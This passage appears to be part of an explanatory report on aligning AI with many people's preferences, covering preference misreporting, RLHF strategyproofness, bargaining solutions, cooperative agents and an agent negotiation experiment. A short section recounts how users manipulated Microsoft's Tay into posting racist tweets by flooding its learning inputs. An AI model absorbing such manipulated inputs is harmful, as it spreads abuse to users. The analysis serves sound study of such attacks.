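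Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international opinion surveys with people's answers, before and after such training. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and for Meta's Llama 2 13B it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. American and Japanese respondents were only 0.26 apart. Every model they tested moved further from the human answers on these surveys. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3 was the only exception, but they doubted that the two versions OpenAI offered were a true before-and-after pair.

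Those models are now old, and newer results are more mixed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models lose more variety of meaning in later training, although they are no less varied before it. Its remedy, annotation-anchored training, reversed the tendency for variety to fall as models fit the later training data more closely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that collapse is not inevitable. Some models gave more varied answers than the target, and fine-tuning on example answers could bring variety closer to the target whether it started too high or too low.

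Variety of text is also an imperfect measure of pluralism, because a model can phrase one opinion in many ways and part of the variety that training removes is bad writing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work in which preference-trained models kept more variety than other models once the researchers counted only high-quality answers. Views that used to appear in separate answers can also end up together in one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the suggestion that standard training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer replies tend to include several perspectives.

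### When matching the population serves people badly

Sampling answers in proportion to a population's opinions can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If opinion splits 60 to 40 and a chatbot samples in proportion, a random user gets the answer they prefer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 60% of users. The case for sampling is that it divides satisfaction more evenly, since the minority gets its answer 40% of the time instead of never.

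The loss is greater when some users need a particular answer. Suppose the college chatbot mentions the Pell Grant in 20% of conversations because 20% of its users want to hear about it. With the earlier numbers, this raises average utility by 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028, compared with 0.14 for always mentioning the grant, and four out of five low-income students don't hear about it. Mentioning it only to the students who need it would raise the average by 0.18. Steerable pluralism could achieve that if the chatbot knew the student's circumstances, but a student who has never heard of the grant will not ask for it. An Overton reply would tell every student about the grant but slightly annoy the majority.

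Sampling also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting it to a window of reasonable answers. This removes the worst cases, but the outcome then depends partly on the developer's judgement. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty with the target population, which might be everyone in the world, a local community or a group of experts, and whose opinions change over time. Social inequality also shapes those opinions, so copying them may reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral.

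A chatbot that learns from each user's past choices and offers more of the same may help create the preferences it appears to discover. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment*, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Halpern and colleagues also worry about echo chambers and propose their small ensembles as a middle course, since a user can choose among a few viewpoints but cannot have one made to order. They do not test whether this helps. Giving everyone the same answer is not neutral either, because it influences everyone's views in the same direction.

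None of these designs settles what to do when everyone has to live with one outcome, as with the parked taxis. If 60% of drivers prefer the right side of the road and 40% the left, a system that reproduced those shares would cause crashes. A city can divide a budget in proportion to opinion, but a bridge that gets only 40% of its funding can't be finished. *LIVS* (2025), a dataset of people's preferences among images of public spaces, illustrates the difficulty. About half of its comparisons were judged neutral, which the paper attributes to persistent tensions between local preferences, though some people may have liked both images equally. The paper concludes that no single, fixed alignment resolves all the local conflicts.

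An ensemble can still help a planner in such a case by predicting what share of people would prefer one plan to another and identifying plans that every reward function ranks below some alternative. To choose among the remaining plans, the planner needs a vote, a bargain or a social welfare function.

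## People who misreport their preferences to steer the system

Votes, welfare functions and ensembles of reward models all start from what people say or show they want. Once people know how a system combines these preferences, some can get a result they prefer by misreporting their own.

A single principal has little reason to mislead an AI system. Researchers model this case as an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from her behaviour. She may act unnaturally, for instance by exaggerating a movement so that the robot notices it, but she does so to teach the robot, because misleading it would only hurt her. With several principals, the robot pursues some combination of their payoffs while each person pursues their own, so a person may gain by teaching the robot something false.

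Suppose two people share an office. One wants it at 20 degrees and the other at 24, and the thermostat sets the average of their requests, 22. The first can get 20 by asking for 16. If the second notices, he can ask for 28 and bring it back to 22, and so on until one of them reaches the end of the dial. The range of the dial then determines who gets the temperature they want. If it runs from 10 to 30, they end up asking for 10 and 30, and the first gets 20. If it runs from 14 to 34, they end up asking for 14 and 34, and the second gets 24.

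Conitzer and colleagues give an example of the same problem in which evaluators rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. By rating it 0 instead of 3, she lowers the average from 5 to 4.

Now suppose a third colleague wants 22 degrees and the thermostat uses the median, the middle request. With requests of 20, 22 and 24, the median is 22. If the person who wants 20 asks for 16 instead, the median is still 22. She can change it only by asking for more than 22, which makes the room even warmer than she wants. The economist Hervé Moulin showed that nobody can gain by misreporting to a median rule when the options lie along a line and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. However, the median doesn't account for how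 much people care. If two people mildly prefer 20 and the third is miserable below 24, the median is 20.

### Gibbard's theorem

Most choices don't lie along a line. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may have any preferences at all, and three or more outcomes are possible, the only rule without chance that always makes honesty the best policy is a dictatorship. (Arrow's theorem is about whether a group ranking can be coherent, even when everyone is honest.)

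In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. If each person always has a best report under such a rule, whatever the others report, the rule must be equivalent to a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. In a *unilateral* rule, one person chooses from a menu and nobody else has any influence. In a *duple* rule, only two outcomes are possible. A *random dictatorship*, which draws a person at random and gives her what she wants, is a lottery over unilateral rules. Drawing two outcomes at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules.

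The theorem shows that under any other rule, lying helps in at least one situation, but not how often it helps. Borda's rule, which standard reward models follow, is an example. In the earlier case, 60% of people ranked three answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. B won with a Borda score of 0.7, against 0.6 for A. If slightly more than a third of the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 0.6 and A, the majority's first choice, wins. An and Du conclude that collecting preference data is itself a problem of designing incentives.

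### Learning from several demonstrators

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), presented at the first Cooperative AI workshop, applies Gibbard's theorem to robots that learn by watching people. In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot serves several humans, each with a private reward function. The paper concentrates on a version in which each human first demonstrates a course of action. The robot then infers what people want and acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. The robot's method turns a set of demonstrations into a course of action, possibly at random, so it is the kind of rule Gibbard's theorem covers.

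A common way to learn from demonstrations is *feature matching*. The robot describes each demonstration by numbers, such as how much time the person spent in each kind of place, and finds a reward function whose best behaviour has the same numbers on average. If it pools demonstrations from N people, it matches their average. A person who wants the average to hit her own target should therefore demonstrate

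N × (her target) − (the sum of the others' demonstrations).

For the first person in the office, this is 2 × 20 − 24 = 16. A demonstrator may be unable to produce exactly these numbers, since nobody can spend negative time in a place, but she can come as close as possible. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can find the closest demonstration quickly, whereas some researchers had hoped that manipulation would be too hard to calculate.

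*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier workshop version, tested the calculation on a 5 by 6 grid with three features. The strategic person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0, respectively. When the other person valued only the first feature, the strategic person did best by being honest. When the other person valued only the third, the program found a distorted route that served the strategic person better than an honest one. So the incentive to mislead depends on how much the principals disagree.

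### Demonstrations that cost something

The main proposal is a *collegial* mechanism, in which people live with the consequences of their demonstrations. Each person then maximises

β × (reward from her own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does later),

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters to her. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. The paper's condition is that β must exceed M, and honesty is then the best policy under any learning method. A dishonest demonstration costs at least one unit of reward, which counts β times, while changing the robot's behaviour can gain her at most M. (The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step. In a task with many steps, the argument needs M to be the largest total, because the gains can add up.)

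If rewards can be any numbers, a person may lose very little by lying, and the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best rewards. If someone is almost indifferent between their top two actions, γ is close to zero and the required stake is very large.

In the office example, a person misreports less when less is at stake in the shared room. Suppose each person teaches the shared thermostat by setting the temperature of a room where they work alone, that discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their ideal temperature, and that the private room counts β times as much as the shared one. The first person's ideal is 20, and the second person honestly sets 24. If only whole degrees are possible, the first person sets 16 when β is 0, 19 when β is 1, and her true ideal of 20 when β is 2. If the dial moves smoothly, her best setting is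 20 − 4/(4β + 1), which approaches 20 as β grows but never reaches it.

Fickinger and colleagues also give an example from voting. Three voters choose among three alternatives, and each voter's utilities add up to 1. The alternative with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. A voter can affect the result only if the other two disagree. Suppose one of them votes for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. She should switch if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for one third of all possible combinations of utilities.

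If each voter also receives what she votes for, with β equal to 1, an honest vote gives her a + 1/3 and switching gives her 2b, where a is the utility of her first choice and b that of her second. A voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would have switched before, but now gets 0.83 from honesty and 0.8 from switching. The manipulable share of possible utilities falls from one third to one ninth, though real voters may cluster in the ninth where lying still benefits them.

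In the grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100, and the group's total reward then rose markedly. Such a high stake may be hard to arrange. According to the earlier version, β grows with the number of demonstrations a person gives and shrinks with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. Someone who trains a robot for an afternoon and then lives with it for ten years has a low β. For a paid rater who compares chatbot answers, β is almost zero because she never has to use the answer she picks, while a user who chooses between two answers to her own question has more at stake.

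Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot let people act in turn and reward each action only the first time a person chooses it, so that people choose actions in order of preference. The robot gives more points to earlier choices, then picks an action at random with probability proportional to its points. It may also stop early and pick any action with equal probability. They prove that the worst-case distortion (the highest possible total value divided by the expected total) grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions. In this small example, the robot picks the middle action only about 30% of the time.

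### Microsoft's Tay

The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, got it to post racist and sexist tweets, as Fortune (2016) reported, and Microsoft shut it down. Fickinger and colleagues identify several conflicts among Tay's principals. Microsoft wanted it to imitate a normal person, most users wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment. The pranksters succeeded by sending a large number of messages and making them extreme. The paper treats the extreme messages as users exaggerating their preferences to pull a compromise towards what they want, and argues that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

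Tay is a weaker example of misreporting than it seems. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" but didn't explain how it worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then also learned the phrases. To the extent that Tay merely repeated what it was told, users weren't shifting an average. The pranksters also may not have misreported their preferences, since they apparently wanted offensive tweets.

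The collegial mechanism discourages abuse by penalizing lying. Work accounts would have discouraged it by making it risky to say anything an employer might dislike, which would also have silenced people with honest but unpopular preferences.

### Payments and checkable answers

Gibbard's theorem assumes that the system can't charge people for their influence. The best-known payment scheme, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG), makes each party pay for the loss its participation causes the others. Suppose three hospitals share a chatbot. Detailed answers are worth $10,000 more than short ones to the first hospital, while short answers are worth $6,000 more to the second and $3,000 more to the third. Detailed answers win, and the first hospital pays the others' combined loss of $9,000. If detailed answers were worth only $5,000 more to the first hospital, it could still win by claiming $10,000, but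 the $9,000 payment would leave it $4,000 worse off.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted such payments to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups. The training maximises the groups' total reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer, but values some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Every group does best by reporting honestly when VCG-style payments are added. Experiments with real language models supported both results.

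Payments may suit hospitals that buy a service together, but they suit millions of chatbot users less well, because what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much they care. Developers could instead pay the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that reward people based on how their answers relate to other people's. But a rater who cares more about the chatbot's politics than about her fee could still lie.

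A developer can encourage honest reports without using payments if the reports can later be checked against the truth. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a navigation app that asks drivers which of two descriptions of the traffic is right and later checks their answers against road sensors. Drivers who were accurate get more weight in the next round, so a driver who wants influence should be honest. Hao and Duan proved that the average loss per round, compared with following the most accurate driver throughout, shrinks towards zero. If the app uses the median instead, this loss may not shrink, even if everyone is honest. But the method does not extend to disagreements about values, because no sensor can check whether a resident prefers a quiet street.

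### What honesty costs in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the final policy and receive no payments. ("Strategyproof" means incentive-compatible.) In one example with two features, the first rater cares only about one, say brevity, and the second only about the other, say references. The method estimates both raters' preferences perfectly and picks the answer with the highest total value to the two raters.

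| Answer | Brevity | References | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater pretends to dislike references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

By lying, the first rater gets answer B, which raises her utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, can also be manipulated.

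Removing every incentive to misreport preferences severely limits the average utility a method can guarantee. A proof based on Gibbard's theorem shows that with k raters, no incentive-compatible method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% for 100 raters. The bound comes from extreme cases, such as when one rater alone decides the answer and their favourite is useless to everyone else.

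They do better by accepting a small incentive to lie and restricting the problem. Their method estimates each rater's weight on every feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights still consistent with the data. It requires that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, which isn't possible if answers A and B are the only options. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from each rater then halves the most a rater can gain by lying. The loss in average utility has two parts. One shrinks as the number of raters grows, but the other grows in proportion to the number of raters, so keeping the second part constant when the number of raters doubles requires four times as many comparisons from each.

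The guarantee on average utility also depends on the median being close to the average, an assumption that fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the Pell Grant example, the median user slightly dislikes seeing the grant mentioned, so the chatbot would leave it out, even though mentioning it would raise average utility.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies a larger family of incentive-compatible methods for systems that face a series of choices between two options. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The system can then settle each choice by a separate vote, as long as an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. Only the side a person takes counts, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Random dictatorship belongs to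 this family, and a single model can reproduce it, at least approximately, by answering at random in the right proportions. Nobody therefore gains by lying about their favourite under distributional pluralism, which gives each answer as often as the population would. The earlier comparison with majority rule left out this advantage.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much total utility random dictatorship would lose, compared with maximising the sum, on four sets of real choices:

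| Choices | Loss of total utility | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which chatbot answer is better (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a car should spare in an accident (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where majorities are larger, since a randomly chosen person then usually agrees with most others. These figures are far better than the worst case, in which random dictatorship can lose almost everything. But they depend on utilities estimated from people's choices, and the food data come from only 19 people.

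The paper also proves that standard RLHF becomes a random dictatorship if raters always choose the option they prefer, each rater has the same share of the comparisons on every question, and the questions in training match those in use. This result is about a model that chooses between two options with the probabilities the fitted scores predict, so it doesn't contradict the finding that RLHF rewards lying. Developers usually train the chatbot further towards the highest-scoring answers. A small change in the scores can then change the answer almost completely, which again gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

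### How often people do it

People adapt to systems that learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people used a custom-built music player. Participants told that the algorithm mainly tracked "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms, such as ignoring a song they enjoyed to avoid getting too many like it. But each listener was steering only their own recommendations, which is closer to the helpful teaching in an assistance game with one principal than to people competing to steer a shared system.

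Other experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five studies, people changed their behaviour to teach it fairness, even when they would not benefit themselves. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more money now and later. This looks more like intuition than calculation, and Kool says in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from his university, WashU, that the motives in the first set of studies are unclear. The results also raise a difficulty for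 collegial mechanisms, because these participants gave up real money to send a message.

People who try to manipulate a system need to understand it. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), people answered survey questions that an algorithm used to predict how much they would pay for something. On average they managed to lower the prediction, but not when the questions asked them to rate films, where the link to the price was hard to guess. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) examined staff who rated themselves and one another. If only an employee's own ratings had counted, their rank in the department would have been about 6.5% higher on average. The study treats this as manipulation, though some employees may sincerely have thought highly of themselves.

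There is little direct evidence of this in RLHF, and none of these studies observed raters lying to pull a shared chatbot away from what other raters wanted. One rater among thousands has little influence, usually doesn't know how the developer will combine the ratings, and may not care much about the result. The incentive to lie is stronger when there are few principals, as with departments that share one model, or when many people coordinate, as Tay's users did. Working out the best lie has also required some skill, but Fickinger and colleagues' program did it very quickly, and an AI representative could do it for anyone who asked.

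## Bargaining between people and between the agents that act for them

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement that each of them can refuse. What people get in a bargain depends on their preferences, as it does under voting rules and welfare functions, but also on what they would have without a deal. When the judge in Santa Monica closed Waymo's charging stations overnight, the neighbours' preferences stayed the same, but any deal now had to be better for them than the injunction.

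### The Nash solution

Suppose two households own a robot that can work ten hours a week, but only if both agree on a schedule. An hour of its work is worth 1 to the first household and 0.4 to the second. Giving all ten hours to the first household produces the utilities (10, 0), giving them all to the second produces (0, 4), and any other division of the ten hours produces utilities on the straight line between these points.

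Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains,

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities from the deal and (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. Without a schedule neither household has a robot, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the first household gets h hours, the product is h × 0.4(10 − h), which is highest when h is 5. The Nash solution is therefore an equal split of the hours, with utilities of (5, 2).

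Now suppose the first household could borrow another robot for four hours a week if the talks failed. The disagreement point becomes (4, 0), and the product (h − 4) × 0.4(10 − h) is highest when h is 7, which gives utilities of (7, 1.2). The first household gets the four hours it could have had anyway, plus half of the remaining six. This is two hours a week more than it would get without the option of borrowing the other robot, even though it never uses that option.

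The table shows how many hours the first household gets under three rules. In the last column nobody has a fallback, but all the second household's utilities are five times as large.

| What the rule maximises | No fallback | First household can borrow a robot | Second household's utilities multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two gains | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
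| Product of the gains | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The sum ignores the fallback and, as in the taxi example, depends on the units. Multiplying the second household's numbers by 5 moves all ten hours from the first household to the second. The same change multiplies every schedule's Nash product by 5, so the schedule with the highest product stays the same.

Nash derived his rule from four conditions, or axioms:

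- *Pareto-optimality*: no other outcome is better for both parties.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or zero point of someone's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. (Arrow's condition of the same name is different, since it concerns how a group ranks two alternatives.)

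Only the product rule meets all four, provided the parties can agree to choose by lottery. To prove it, Nash rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the highest product is at (1, 1) and the disagreement point is at (0, 0). No outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery giving it a small chance and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1. All the possible outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. In that larger set, the solution must be (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto-optimality. By independence, removing the extra outcomes doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

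In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small items. The best trade by his rule gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values more than Jack does, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

With more than two people, the rule multiplies everyone's gains, and the product is called *Nash welfare*. If everyone's fallback is 0, the rule favours an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. But suppose the people who would get 3 could already get 1.9 elsewhere. For one person from each half, the first answer then gives gains of 0.1 and 2, with a product of 0.2, and the second gives gains of 1.1 and 1, with a product of 1.1. The rule now favours the unequal answer, because it favours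 people who would otherwise gain almost nothing from the deal, who may not be the worst off.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is open to doubt. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a different set of four axioms and reached a solution that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two parties can choose among deals worth (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or a lottery over them, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both solutions give each party 75. If a deal worth (100, 70) is added, the second party can get at least as much as before for any given amount the first party receives. The Nash solution nevertheless moves to the new deal, and the second party drops from 75 to 70. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, both parties rise to about 77.

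### The objection that bargaining rewards power

Being able to borrow another robot doesn't increase the first household's need for this one, but it raises the household's share from five hours to seven. In the same way, the Nash solution favours anyone with money, lawyers or other offers over someone who badly needs a deal. This is a merit if the solution is meant to predict what hard bargainers will agree on, but it needs a defence if the solution is meant as a standard of fairness. Nash's paper supports both readings, because he writes about what rational people should expect and also about "fair bargains". He justified symmetry by equal bargaining skill, not by equal moral claims.

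His model also leaves out the power to affect the other party's well-being without their consent. Waymo's cars, for example, can keep a street awake without the residents' agreement. Suppose the first household has no other robot but can make the second's life worse by 2 units without making itself worse off. If it threatens to do so whenever talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, −2), and the product rule raises its share to 7.5 hours, even though it never carries out the threat.

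In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) separated the threat point from the status quo, let the outcome depend on both, and dropped the symmetry assumption. This produced a class of solutions rather than a single formula, so someone still has to decide how much a threat should count.

One practical reply to the objection is that people who can walk away will reject a deal that gives them less than their fallback, so a rule that ignores fallbacks works only if somebody can force them to stay. Another is that society can change the fallback without changing the rule. A law against threats would return the households' fallback to (0, 0), and the injunction in Santa Monica improved the neighbours' position in the same way.

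A designer could also replace the real disagreement point with a hypothetical one, such as what each party would have if everyone respected everyone else's rights. This brings bargaining theory closer to contractualism, the view that moral rules are those people could reasonably agree to. Choosing the baseline then requires most of the moral judgement, and the Nash product only divides the gains above it. When two companies negotiate over a shared system, the real disagreement point is hard to avoid. But a developer who builds one chatbot for millions of people isn't negotiating with them, and so has much less reason to give more weight to users with better alternatives.

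Scale invariance also has a drawback. Suppose an hour is worth five times as much to the second household because somebody there has become disabled and depends on the robot. The product rule still splits the hours equally, because it treats greater need the same as a change of units. People who think comparing benefits between people is meaningless will see no problem, but anyone who accepts Harsanyi's view that people make such comparisons all the time has a reason to prefer a weighted sum.

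### Nash welfare as a training objective

Economists and computer scientists use Nash welfare to divide goods, including indivisible ones, and Dafoe and colleagues list it among the fairness rules that cooperative AI could draw on. Work on training language models also draws on it. Cai and colleagues mention pessimistic Nash bargaining, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, as one of several methods that combine the utilities of different groups through a welfare or bargaining objective. "Pessimistic" here means that the method evaluates a policy using a cautious estimate of its value. Caution is useful because Nash welfare multiplies the groups' gains, so a small error in estimating a small gain can greatly change the result. If a group really gains 0.1 but the reward model estimates 0.2, the estimated product is twice what it should be, even if the other gains are estimated correctly.

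A developer who trains on Nash welfare must choose a fallback, meaning what each group would get if they failed to agree. The earlier 60–40 example assumed a fallback of 0, as if everyone would otherwise get their last choice. Maximising the product then gave answer A, the majority's first choice, 20% of the time and answer B otherwise. If the majority could switch to a rival chatbot worth 0.5 to them, on a scale where their first choice is worth 2, A's share would double to 40%. The fallback could also be the chatbot before training, or no chatbot at all, and each choice would give a different policy.

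### Agents with different ideas of fairness

If each person has their own agent, no developer picks a single welfare function for everybody. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the people who train the agents have picked different welfare functions.

In a simple example, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Bach has the higher sum of payoffs, while Stravinsky has the higher minimum. Letting a coin toss that both can see decide the concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product, 4.5. If an agent trained to maximise the sum plays one trained to maximise the minimum, the first will keep choosing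 Bach and the second Stravinsky. Both will get 0, although each is following a reasonable idea of fairness.

The problem disappears if the game is symmetric, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). Every welfare function that treats the players alike then accepts a fair coin toss between the two outcomes, so the agents don't need to use the same welfare function.

Stastny and colleagues also tested a more complex game in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. The players can collect some coins only together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also collect coins of its own colour alone. The players' total reward is highest if they always collect the shared coins. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the less favoured player can also take some of its own coins, but a partner trained to maximise the total may treat this as cheating and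 retaliate by blocking all further progress.

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, the pairs did slightly worse when both agents had learned the same welfare function, and much worse when they had learned different ones.

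Their remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which has a list of welfare functions it accepts. If its partner seems to follow a different function on the list, the agent picks again from the list instead of retaliating. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. The table gives results from the coin game, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under one of the welfare functions.

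| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.82 |
| Sum | Less inequality | 0.12 |
| Less inequality | Sum | 0.92 |
| Sum | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Less inequality | 0.91 |
| Either | Either | 0.91 |

The clash occurred in only one direction, presumably because only the less favoured player has a reason to take coins of its own. Making just one of the two clashing agents flexible prevented most of the loss.

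But flexible agents are easy to exploit. In the concert game, a flexible first player whose partner accepts only Stravinsky gets 2 instead of a possible 4. That is better than 0, but it gives the partner's owner a reason to train a stubborn agent. If both owners reason this way, both get nothing. They are then in the same position as the drivers in Chicken, except that they commit themselves by training an agent. Stastny and colleagues argue that agents in general face this trade-off, and that beyond a certain point they can become more robust to partners with other norms only by becoming easier to exploit.

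Their agents also knew their partners' rewards exactly and had a list of acceptable welfare functions that the researchers wrote by hand, advantages that real agents would lack. Adopting the Nash solution wouldn't settle the matter either, because both owners would first have to accept its axioms.

### Contracts between learning agents

In simpler failures, the agents agree on which outcome is better for both, but each gains by cheating. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let such agents sign contracts that move reward from one to another. One agent proposes a contract, and any other can veto it. Once the contract is in force, the agents can still act as they like, but it automatically changes their rewards.

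In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract makes a player who defects pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| First player | Second player | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| cooperates | defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defects | defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

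Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, and both end up with −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice for each player, whatever the other does. Both then get −1, which gives each a reason to sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, self-interested agents will always end up maximising their total reward. In their proof, the agent that proposes the contract offers the others exactly what they would get without one and keeps the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could add a signing fee of just under 1, which would leave the other player barely above −2 and bring the proposer close to 0. The Nash bargaining solution would give each of them −1. Limiting the payments would make the result fairer but might lower the total. Letting several agents make proposals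 is not an easy fix, because the guarantee of maximum total reward then fails. An agent may act to improve what it would get without a contract before another agent makes an offer.

The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four or eight agents. In one of them, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. Agents are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning, so selfish agents leave the river dirty. The contract rewards an agent for each piece of waste it removes. Ordinary training often failed to find good contracts in the harder games, so the researchers first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which to propose and accept. Agents trained this way earned more in total than agents without contracts in nearly every case. The exception was an apple-harvesting game with only two agents, who had so much room that there was hardly a dilemma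 to solve. In the three more complex games, agents trained this way also did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents.

In another game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars as they merge into one lane. Each moment of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. When the ambulance can offer to pay the cars to let it pass, the total reward rises sharply. But traffic law already requires drivers to give way to an ambulance, and including that duty in the game would change the disagreement point and make the payment unnecessary. The contracts in these experiments are also enforced automatically, and the researchers designed the possible terms of each one by hand, which is much harder to do for agents that negotiate in ordinary language.

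### Language models that negotiate for people

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

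Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus agent got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus users also made about two more deals each.

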